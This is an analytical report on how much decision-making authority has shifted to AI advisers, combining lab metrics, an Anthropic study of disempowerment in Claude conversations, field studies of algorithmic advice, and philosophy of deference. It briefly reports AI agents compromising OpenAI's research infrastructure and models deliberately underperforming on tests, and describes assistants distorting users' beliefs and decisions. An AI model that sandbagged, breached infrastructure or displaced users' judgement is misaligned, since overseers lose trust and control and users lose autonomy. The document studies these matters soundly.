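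OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often agents succeeded without help at research tasks that staff had given them. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The Rundown AI cautions that the mix of tasks changed, so the rise may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to hand over. Results also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

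About 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's 46%, which measures success on delegated research tasks rather than human involvement in code changes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that the company's AI research as a whole had not accelerated significantly, and that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of it.

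| Company | What it reported | Tasks or decisions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks unaided | Tasks |
| Google DeepMind | People steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes | Tasks |
| Anthropic | Its model Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August | Tasks |
| Google DeepMind | Agents choose some experiments and manage part of the computing budget | Decisions |

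*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports Anthropic's 26% figure, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

OpenAI said in its September report that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. That small share is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because an agent can recommend cancelling a project in one sentence, while fixing a program may take thousands of lines.

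Tasks can also shape the decisions that follow them. The Rundown AI mentions an Anthropic example in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer had formal authority over that decision, but whether she had real authority depends on how well she could judge a diagnosis and a test she hadn't done herself.

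The last row of the table describes an actual transfer of decisions. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini development at Google. The company has not disclosed what share of the budget is involved. If managers set that share deliberately and can take it back, this is delegation rather than drift.

### Why owners might keep control

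Owners have strong reasons to resist these pressures, since they lose money or reputation when a system goes wrong. OpenAI was still able to intervene in 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

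In August OpenAI imposed further restrictions on one model, Astra. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, according to OpenAI. The company could restrict a particular system, but its researchers quickly put most of the freed computing power to other uses.

An organisation can also set an adviser's influence by rule. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes combining an AI recommendation with the result of an independently validated method, and giving the AI a weight between 0 and 1. If the adviser recommends a hardship payment of £800 and the validated method gives £600, the office pays £750 at a weight of 0.75. If new evidence makes the adviser look less reliable, the office might lower the weight to 0.25 and pay £650. The weight depends mainly on the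 adviser's tested record, not on its stated confidence.

In Dixon's simulations, this approach did better than five simpler policies when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the established method did better. Dixon's approach needs an established method to fall back on, which in the benefits office means officers who can decide an appeal from the raw file. The budget may no longer pay for them. Another limitation is that averaging works for payments but not for a decision to grant or refuse.

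Liability can also encourage caution, because a company that must pay for wrong decisions has a reason to prevent them. The effect depends largely on what courts and insurers accept as proof of care. If they accept a signature, the cheapest precaution is to keep a reviewer who signs everything. The company has a reason to give reviewers enough time if courts and insurers ask how many errors, planted as a test, the reviewers catch.

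### How AI advisers differ from human staff

Organisations have long depended on people who know more than their bosses. A minister can't check an engineer's calculations for a bridge, yet ministers have not lost control of public works to engineers. Economists call the difficulty of controlling a better-informed subordinate a *principal–agent problem*, and Christiano thought that the loss of control to AI would at first look much like one. Both involve a gap in knowledge, the effort of monitoring and the risk that the adviser's recommendations don't quite fit what the organisation wants.

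Organisations cannot rely on all the same safeguards with AI advisers as with human experts. An engineer has reason to be careful even when nobody is checking, because she could lose her job, licence and reputation. An AI adviser has no career to protect, so its owner must rely on training and testing. Tomašev and colleagues say, however, that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They add that a badly specified training objective can cause similar problems, and that advanced models have deliberately underperformed on tests in controlled experiments.

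Human staff also object to some instructions. An officer told to refuse more appeals might complain to her union or a newspaper, while an AI adviser given the same instruction might recommend more refusals without objecting. Management researchers call the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically the *zone of indifference*. Tomašev and colleagues argue that for current AI systems this zone covers nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, and that small misunderstandings can therefore pass unchallenged along a chain of AI agents.

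Staff mistakes are also less uniform. If one of the twenty officers misreads a new rule, about 50 appeals a month are at risk, compared with all 1,000 if the adviser misreads it. Another officer may catch a colleague's error, but a second copy of the same adviser would probably repeat it.

The number of AI agents also matters, because an organisation can add them much faster than it can hire and train people to supervise them. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". The people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from taking it back. An ordinary office is far from this position, since it could probably replace its AI adviser with another vendor's, though perhaps not with people.

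In one respect, an AI adviser should be easier to control than a human expert. The office can give it the same file a hundred times, changing one detail each time, and see which details affect its recommendation. An officer would remember the file and realise it was a test. The office can also run a new version of the adviser on thousands of closed appeals before using it on live ones. But someone has to know the right decisions in those closed appeals, which is difficult if the office has stopped training people to make them.

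## How much authority has already moved?

Organisations are under pressure to hand decisions to AI advisers, but we can't infer from this how many decisions people have handed over. The AI companies' own figures mostly count tasks rather than decisions. The other evidence comes from chat transcripts, opinion polls, field studies of courts and welfare offices, and two prominent cases in government.

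### What people hand over in private conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

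The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might distort her value judgement by pressuring her to rank economic needs above conservation when she wouldn't do so herself. Her action would be distorted if she asked it to draft a public comment and sent the draft even though it didn't reflect her position.

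The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person valued or did next, so they measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls access to drugs and shapes how patients understand their health. Every visit could disempower the patient, but it does so only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers her own interest.

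The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of potential. Where it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user expressing regret. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group so that the researchers could study patterns without reading individual chats.

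| Potential for | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | About 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | About 76,000 |
| Distorted value judgements | About 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | About 48,000 |
| Distorted actions | About 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | About 17,000 |

The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column is an illustration, not a count of Claude's traffic. It assumes an imaginary chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a volume Sharma and colleagues also use. The column counts conversations, so one heavy user could account for many of them.

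The row on actions is the most relevant to authority. A "severe" rating, which is rare, means that the user leaves many decisions in several areas of life to the assistant. A "moderate" rating means that the user regularly leaves it some significant but isolated decisions. The hypothetical chatbot would have about 880,000 conversations a day rated "moderate".

These rates are rough, as Sharma and colleagues warn. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. When severe cases are rarer than 1 in 1,000, even a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations could inflate the total considerably.

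The potential was highest in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind (about 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary), compared with roughly 5% for health and for society and culture. The chart shows about 3% for legal and government matters and close to zero for software development. Software made up about 40% of the conversations, which lowers the overall rate. The rate would probably be higher for an assistant used mainly for personal advice.

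In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending. They sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next instruction. Users with these patterns asked what to do, and Claude told them instead of helping them work it out. Anthropic says they were not passively manipulated. Authority can evidently pass to an adviser at the user's own request, much as it did in the benefits office.

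The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and actions in 0.018%. These are roughly 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and 2% of those with the same potential for distorted actions. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the assistant, and someone with a false belief doesn't know it is false.

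### Deference without disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment. Children defer to their parents and patients to their doctors, often sensibly. Someone who follows an assistant's career advice to the letter and ends up in work that suits her values has deferred without being disempowered. In this report's terms, real authority over her career has still moved to the assistant, though that may not have been a mistake.

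The study therefore doesn't directly measure how much authority has moved. Its rating for actions comes closest, because it records how much a user leaves to the assistant, but it covers only decisions that involve personal values. If the assistant helps with a technical task, the rating is "none". The analysts in the Anthropic trial would probably have been rated "none" too, even though their coding agent swayed most of their technical choices.

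### More common over time, and better liked

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Conversations on high-risk subjects became more frequent, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the shift in subjects can't explain the whole increase.

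The cause is unclear. New Claude models came out around that time, but the rise took several months. People may have become more willing to discuss their problems with an AI system. As the models made fewer basic errors, users would also have had fewer failures to complain about, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated. This last possibility is serious because it could produce a rising trend even if nobody's behaviour changed.

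Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. When there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually become distorted, approval fell below average. It stayed above average for people who had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false.

A company that trained its assistant to win approval might therefore teach it to take over more of its users' decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a *preference model*, which developers use in training to predict which responses people will like. Picking the responses the model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones on 360 artificial prompts written to invite such responses. Training of this kind might not make the problem worse, but it wouldn't fix it.

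### Asking is not obeying

Polls show that asking AI for advice is now common, at least among the young. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. But people who have asked AI for advice do not necessarily rely on it. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half of respondents had used AI at most a few times in the past month.

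Fewer people consult AI about voting. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 21% had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% had used it, or planned to, to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Even people in this smaller group might ask AI to compare two candidates and then vote for the one they already preferred. Eight in ten adults in the poll wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

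Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* describes a British poll by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. More than half of the adults who had turned to AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. The result excludes people who never asked AI for such advice, who probably think less of it.

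None of these polls measured whether people did what the AI recommended. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that researchers should find out where consultation becomes deference and where people stay sceptical. A British trial that Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2025 offers some early evidence. Some of its roughly 2,300 participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75% of those later said that they had followed its advice. This figure is high, but it relies on their own reports, and some would have done the same thing anyway, since advice such as sleeping more or calling a sister often matches what people already meant to do.

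### Judges and caseworkers

Public offices used algorithmic advice long before chat systems existed, and researchers could observe the decisions made there. In many of these cases, officials kept much of their authority.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received a score estimating how likely a convicted person was to reoffend. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But the judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

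The judges were especially lenient with young defendants, although young people reoffend more. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider the young less to blame, so this leniency looks like an error only if the sole aim is to prevent crime. The score measured only part of what the judges cared about, so its congruence with them, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, was low. That gave the judges good reason to keep deciding for themselves.

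Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a field experiment on decisions about whether to release people after arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin. A simple formula used facts such as a person's age and criminal record to estimate the risk that they would miss a court date or commit a new crime, and then generated a recommendation. The researchers randomised which of about 1,900 cases came with this advice, and it made little overall difference to the decisions. A later analysis by several of the same researchers found that the advice did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate and that the formula alone would have done worse than the judge, so it was reasonable to ignore much of the advice.

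Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that gave each report of possible abuse or neglect a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. For the highest scores, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that the tool had changed how staff decided, but that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required approval.

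The staff had other information, including what the caller had said and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. They missed some wrong scores, but did better than laboratory results on following wrong advice might suggest. They also had experience screening calls without the tool.

Officials don't always resist. From 2014 Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a formula to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Their reasons for leaving it unchanged included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. The officers in the benefits office face the same pressures, and their workplace is more like a Polish job centre than like an American courtroom, where judges have high status, secure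 posts and a tradition of independence.

All these tools were crude by current standards. A judge who sees a risk score of 5 still has to decide what it means for the sentence. A chat system can read the whole file, recommend a ruling and draft the reasons, leaving the official much less to do before signing. It may also be right far more often, which would make ignoring it harder to justify. The older studies show that officials can resist weak advice under some conditions, but this gives little reason to expect them to resist strong advice.

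### Advice at the top of government

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* in 2025 that he used AI tools in his work, according to Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT* (2025). He said he asked them for a second opinion, for instance about what others had done or whether to take the opposite view. His office said that he did not enter sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes "didn't vote for ChatGPT". Her objection is about legitimacy, and it would matter most if the chatbot had changed his decisions, but nothing he said in the interview shows that it had.

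Kristersson was still prime minister in December 2026, according to the official profile, Regeringskansliet's *Ulf Kristersson* (2022). Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) reports that the government barred its staff from using the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude from 26 October because of concerns about data security. Enikos' *Σουηδία* (2026) adds that staff could use Microsoft Copilot instead, under a special security agreement. The government limited which companies receive its officials' questions, but officials could still ask AI for advice.

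In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, would become a minister in charge of public procurement, the process by which the state awards contracts to companies. The decree appointing the cabinet made Rama responsible for Diella's creation and operation, so a person kept the formal authority.

Diella was still appearing as a "virtual minister" on 17 November 2026, when it presented a new centralised procurement system in a video message, according to JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026). Rama has said that the aim is to run procurement entirely through AI, according to 24 ore's *Rama*. Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama* reports him saying that everything in procurement passes through Diella. A second assistant, Gjoni, is due to join it.

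The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has been more modest. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated announcement from the government's media agency (MIA), reports her goal of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, which implies that AI was not yet a regular part of the process. Both statements could be true if bids pass through a system with Diella's name on it while officials still choose the winners.

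Albania's Diella has a title but may decide very little, unlike the adviser in the benefits office, which decides nearly everything without one. Public attention to Diella's title could even distract from ordinary software in the same ministries that has more influence.

### Who decides in these cases?

The first of the three tests is how often the outcome would differ without the adviser. Only the Dane County experiment measures this well, because cases were randomly assigned to come with advice or without it, and the adviser there had little authority. The scores in Virginia and Allegheny County changed some decisions. Nobody knows what most users would have done without the assistant in private conversations, or what Kristersson would have done. Applying the test to Diella would require the Albanian government to publish Diella's assessments of bids alongside the officials' final choices.

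The best evidence on whether people can spot bad recommendations comes from an accident in Allegheny County, where staff caught some of the bad ones but not all. In the Claude conversations, users seldom pushed back against the assistant's moral judgements, but without a record of how often the advice was bad, this can't show how well they spot bad advice.

The public offices did better at withdrawing the arrangement. Virginia's judges went back to relying less on the scores without anyone ordering them to, and Poland abolished its system in 2019. Sweden could drop two chatbots at once, but it had a third ready, so we don't know how its officials would manage with none. About 1 in 2,500 Claude conversations showed severe dependence, in which a person seemed unable to get through the day without the assistant. Many other users may rely on it for particular decisions without ever having had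 reason to notice.

On this evidence, AI advisers have real authority over some people's private decisions, and over official decisions in a few offices, but nobody can say what share of decisions that is. The most useful missing data are officials' judgements recorded before they see the advice, their final decisions, and how those decisions turned out. An office that already uses an AI adviser could collect these data for a random sample of cases. It would need to do so every year, because a single measurement can't show whether authority is still moving.

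Private use is harder to study because researchers would have to follow the same people over many conversations, with their consent, and later ask what they did and whether they still agree with it. Comparable figures from other companies would also help, since people may choose different assistants for different purposes. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so another company could run the same analysis on its own conversations.

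## Is it wrong to defer to an adviser that judges better?

Even complete data on who decides would not show whether people make a mistake by deferring. As the earlier arithmetic showed, an officer can make fewer errors by signing everything a more accurate adviser recommends. Some philosophers think better results can justify deference. Others think a person who stops judging for herself loses something that accuracy can't replace.

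### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His well-known answer, which he calls the *service conception*, is that an authority earns its position by helping people do what they already had good reason to do.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates Raz's theory of authority with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Under the *dependence thesis*, the board should base its rules mainly on reasons that already apply to the members, such as their interest in a well-run marina. Under the *normal justification thesis*, the board normally has authority over a member if she is likely to act better on those reasons by accepting its rules as binding than by weighing the reasons herself. Under the *pre-emption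 thesis*, the rule then replaces the reasons that the board was meant to weigh. A member who would enjoy a water slide shouldn't treat her enjoyment as a reason to break the rule, because the board has already counted it.

Raz adds an *independence condition*, which limits the argument to matters on which acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide about them, but she might reasonably object if it tried to choose her friends.

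Raz was writing about commands, which create duties, whereas an AI adviser only makes recommendations. But an officer who defers to the adviser does something similar to obeying a command, since she grants a claim because the adviser recommended it. Raz's conditions can therefore help test whether she should defer.

The dependence thesis is harder for an AI adviser to satisfy than it looks. In the benefits office, recommendations should depend on the law and the claimant's circumstances. If the vendor has tuned the adviser to reduce the number of refusals that courts overturn, its recommendations partly serve a different purpose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, call relationships between people and AI systems "layered" because the company that provides the system also shapes the interaction. An adviser might also reach correct answers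 from patterns that aren't reasons. If appeals from one postcode usually succeed, it could learn to recommend granting them, even though living there is no reason to grant a claim.

The normal justification thesis compares one adviser with one person on one subject at a time. The same adviser could meet that standard for a new recruit on nearly every appeal, and for a specialist in hardship cases on every subject except hardship.

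Pre-emption makes sense only if the adviser has weighed the reasons that its recommendation replaces. If the adviser has read a payslip correctly and the officer counts it again, she gives the payslip too much weight. But if the claimant has told her something that isn't in the file, she can add it without counting anything twice, because the adviser never weighed it. It is hard for her to find out what the adviser weighed. A club member can ask the board what it considered, but an AI system's explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

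The independence condition gives the officer little protection. The appeal concerns the claimant's income, not her own life, so her wish to decide it herself counts for little against the claimant's interest in a correct decision. If the adviser really is better and meets Raz's other conditions, she may be wrong *not* to defer. (Whether the office may exercise power over citizens in this way is a further question, and Raz accepted that these conditions don't always suffice for legitimacy.)

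### The case for thinking for oneself

Kant, in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), defined enlightenment as people's emergence from self-imposed immaturity, meaning the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He blamed this immaturity on laziness and cowardice. In his example, someone who has a book to think for him, a pastor to act as his conscience and a physician to prescribe his diet needs only to pay. A subscription to a single chat assistant can now cover all three roles.

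Taken literally, Kant's complaint about deferring to others would rule out following a dietician's advice, which Ian Proops's *Kant on Enlightenment* calls too drastic. Kant's considered view was narrower. He objected to taking another's word on matters that a person can settle by reason alone, which for him included morality, but he accepted that people can learn of a great man's death from letters and official announcements. Proops finds the pastor and the book much better examples than the physician of the deference Kant opposed.

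Proops also finds two kinds of immaturity in the essay. A person may let someone else do the thinking, like a toddler in a baby walker, or may think only under someone else's direction, like a child on leading-strings. An officer who signs recommendations unread shows the first kind. An officer who thinks hard about a one-page summary, but one in which the adviser has left out three of the five grounds of appeal, shows the second.

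Kant thought that people in official posts must carry out their orders but must be free to criticise those orders in public. So he would not necessarily have told either officer to follow her own judgement at work. On his view, an officer who publishes her doubts about the adviser may be more enlightened than one who quietly overrules it.

John Stuart Mill was more concerned with what deference does to a person's abilities and character. In *On Liberty* (1859), he allowed that customs deserve some deference as evidence of what other people have learned from experience. But he added that their experience may be too narrow, that they may have misread it, and that a custom that suits most people may not suit everyone. A good AI adviser might overcome these problems by drawing on far more experience and fitting its advice to the individual.

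Mill's remaining objection applies however good the advice is. He argued that someone who does a thing merely because it is the custom makes no choice, and that people exercise judgement, and even moral preference, only in choosing. He granted that such a person might stay on a good path and out of harm's way, but asked what the person's "comparative worth" as a human being would be. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and try court cases, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them.

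The claim that mental abilities need use fits the evidence from pilots fairly well, though the results for doctors are mixed. But it only supports making many of our own choices, not all of them. A person who leaves her tax return to an adviser may have more time for decisions that exercise her judgement better. Mill was also defending people's freedom in matters that mainly concern themselves. An officer's refusal affects someone else, so she can't excuse a wrong one by saying that making the decision developed her character.

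Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, defines authority as the right to command and be obeyed, and autonomy as making the final decisions about what one should do. An autonomous person may listen to advice, but must determine for herself whether it is good. She can learn about her moral duties as a mathematician learns from other mathematicians, by recognising that their arguments are valid, but not as people learn from an explorer, by accepting reports of things they can't see. Since Wolff regards autonomy as a person's primary obligation, he concludes that no state seems to have a right to obedience.

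Wolff concedes that it can be reasonable to defer to a doctor, and wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. But he insists that people who give up their autonomy remain responsible for what they do. On this view, an officer who signs a cruel decision because her adviser recommended it still shares the blame, even though she gave up her own judgement.

### Choosing to defer

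If autonomy means making the final decision, a person can apparently exercise it by deciding to defer. Wolff himself describes a passenger on a sinking ship who does what the captain says because disobedience would cause dangerous confusion. He doesn't count this as obedience, because the passenger has judged for himself that following orders is best. Similarly, someone who examines an adviser's record, decides which questions to leave to it and stays ready to take them back keeps control over whether to defer.

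Raz's theory gives a related response to Wolff. If following an adviser helps a person act on reasons she already had, she isn't simply submitting to someone else's will. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) examines the dispute between Raz and Wolff.

This works well for a patient who chooses a surgeon, but less well for the benefits office, where authority passed to the adviser gradually and there was no single decision in which the officers could have exercised their autonomy. Even when someone deliberately chooses to defer, how far that choice can bind them later remains an open question about consent.

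### Should an expert's view replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about belief. Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's pre-emption thesis from actions to beliefs, arguing that an authority's view should replace a person's own reasons on the question instead of being added to them. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she set out to show that belief on authority can be rational even for people who accept the modern value of autonomy. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the justification for deferring comes from the believer's own conscientious judgement. A person should defer if she judges that the authority's belief is more likely to survive her later reflection than one she works out alone. Thermometers and GPS systems also count as authorities in this sense.

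The main argument for replacement is that deferring only some of the time lowers accuracy. Suppose the officer who is right 80% of the time follows her own view in a random quarter of her disagreements with the 95% accurate adviser. If their errors are independent, as assumed earlier, she will make about 88 errors in 1,000 appeals, instead of the 50 she would make by always deferring.

But a sensible officer wouldn't pick at random. Suppose that in 30 of the disagreements she has seen a document the adviser never received, and that she is right in 24 of those. If she overrules the adviser only in these 30 appeals, her errors fall from 50 to 32. Dormandy argues similarly that a person who properly combines an authority's view with her other reasons can reach the truth as well as one who replaces those reasons with the authority's view, and in some ways better.

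Christoph Jäger objects in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that replacing one's own reasons with an authority's belief gives especially bad results when the two already agree. A student who understands a proof would have to set that understanding aside and believe the theorem only because her teacher does. Her belief would still be true, but she would have a worse basis for it.

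Raz's original version lets the person still weigh the extra document, because a directive replaces only the reasons that the authority was meant to weigh. In Zagzebski's thesis, as Jäger describes it, the authority's judgment replaces all of the person's previous reasons on the question. AI advisers often work from an incomplete file, so the critics' view is more plausible for them.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that AI worsens the problems with replacing one's own reasoning with an expert's judgment. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered whatever they know. The system also gives fewer signs of trouble than a human expert, who may hesitate or admit doubt. And a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis gets no other reasoning in its place.

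Lange therefore proposes that AI output should count as one strong reason among others. People should defer by default to a system that has proved more reliable than they are in its field, but should withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

| When to reconsider | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the field in which testing has validated the system | The law changed last month |
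| Evidence points to systematic bias or recurring errors | An audit finds that the adviser misreads payslips |
| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A specialist in hardship cases reaches the opposite view |
| The user has an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider | The claimant brings a letter that isn't in the file |

These conditions are sensible, but they bring Lange's proposal closer to replacement than it first appears. An ordinary officer who reads the same file as the adviser but reaches a different conclusion meets none of them, because she is less reliable and has no new evidence. She must therefore set her conclusion aside.

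Lange also expects the approach to preserve expertise, because people have to stay alert for exceptions. But if the adviser is excellent, exceptions will be rare, and an officer who waits for them will get as little practice as an operator of an automated plant.

For default deference to a system, Lange requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice the exceptions. Few systems qualified when Lange wrote, although some narrow medical imaging tools came close. AI systems have since become much more capable, but a better model meets only the accuracy requirement. The other two depend on how developers and offices test and monitor it.

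### Advice about means and advice about ends

An adviser may know better than anyone how to reach a goal but be no better at judging whether the goal is worth reaching. If someone wants to retire at 60, the adviser can work out how much she needs to save, and she can later see whether the plan worked. But whether to retire at 60 or keep a job she loves is partly a question about what her life is for, and the adviser's good forecasts don't show that it can answer that question.

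Suppose an AI system could predict what a person would choose after careful thought, and was right 95% of the time. Its predictions would be useful evidence, especially if she tends to choose badly when tired. But if she adopted every prediction, nobody could check the system's accuracy any longer, because she would have stopped making the choices that the predictions are supposed to match.

A lot of advice mixes means and ends. "You should have the operation" combines an estimate of the patient's chances with a view about how much pain a longer life is worth. A patient can ask for the estimate first, then judge for herself whether the pain is worth it. This separation helps but isn't complete, because someone still has to decide which outcomes to estimate. Technical choices like these can steer the final decision, as they did in Anthropic's trial with data analysts.

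### Why moral deference seems worse

Many philosophers find deference about right and wrong troubling even when the adviser is reliable. Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether she ought to report a colleague's fraud. It says she should, and she does, without understanding why. She may well have done the right thing, but her lack of understanding still seems troubling.

Alison Hills argued in 2009 that people in this position lack moral understanding. The woman may know that she should report her colleague, but she can't explain to him why or work out what to do in a slightly different case. She may also deserve less credit for reporting him, because she did it to follow the system's advice and not out of concern for the people he cheated.

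As Proops explains, Kant thought it unjust to demand that lay people follow a clergyman's reason on moral questions, because the clergyman can't take over responsibility for what they do. An AI adviser can't take over that responsibility either. Moral advice is also harder to check than a weather forecast, because there is no agreed list of moral truths to compare it with. Testers can look for inconsistencies or factual mistakes, but an adviser could pass such tests and still base its advice on the wrong values.

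Defenders of moral deference, such as Paulina Sliwa (2012), point out that sensible people already rely on others' moral judgement. If a woman suspects that she wants to report a colleague because he got the promotion she had hoped for, she has good reason to trust a fair-minded friend over herself. She can see that her judgement is unreliable in this case even if she generally understands morality well.

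David Enoch argued in 2014 that the risk of wronging other people can require deference. An officer who knows she is prejudiced against a group of claimants shouldn't insist on her own moral judgement for the sake of her moral development, because the claimants would be harmed by her mistakes. She owes it to them to listen to a more reliable judge if one is available.

These are good answers for particular decisions, especially when the decision is urgent or a person has reason to distrust herself. She can also ask for the reasons afterwards and come to understand them, as Wolff's mathematician does. The answers are less convincing as a defence of deferring on every moral question for years. The woman with the colleague needed enough moral judgement to suspect her own motives and to recognise that her friend was fair-minded.

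### A route, a treatment and a marriage

Deferring to a navigation app is the easiest case. The app has data on traffic that the driver can't see, and she finds out within the hour whether it got her there. It easily meets Raz's conditions, Zagzebski explicitly counts such systems as authorities, and Kant's objection to borrowed judgement doesn't apply to facts about roads. Mill might regret the lost practice, but a driver has better uses for her judgement. If she sees a flooded road ahead, she has evidence that the app probably lacks, and she should turn round. Even here, the app's default goal is usually the earliest arrival, so a driver who would enjoy the coast road has to enter that preference herself.

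Suppose a patient with incurable cancer can choose between two treatments. One would give her about 20 months to live, with severe side effects for 10 of them. The other would give her about 14 fairly comfortable months. If the adviser estimates these figures better than her doctors do, she has good reason to accept its estimates.

The choice also depends on how much she values time with severe side effects. If a month with them is worth 30% of a comfortable month to her, the longer treatment is worth 13 comfortable months (10 + 0.3 × 10), and the gentler one is better. At 50%, the longer treatment is worth 15 and is the better choice. The two are equally good at 40%. A scan can't measure her percentage, and a single percentage may be too crude, since she might put up with almost anything to reach her daughter's wedding.

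The adviser could still help with this part of the decision by telling her, if the evidence supports it, that patients often find the side effects easier or harder to live with than they expected. She might also be too ill or frightened to weigh the options, and ask her husband or doctor to choose. Insisting that she decide alone would be a strange way to respect her autonomy. An AI adviser could perhaps take on this role too, but it would need to learn what she cares about, not just what other patients prefer on average.

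Deferring is harder to justify when the decision is whether to leave a marriage. The normal justification thesis requires some reason to think the adviser would judge better, and evidence for this is hard to get. A woman who leaves never learns how staying would have turned out, and leaving may change what she wants. The adviser has heard only her side, perhaps only on bad evenings, while she has years of experience she could never fully describe. Under Lange's fourth condition, she would nearly always have grounds to reconsider.

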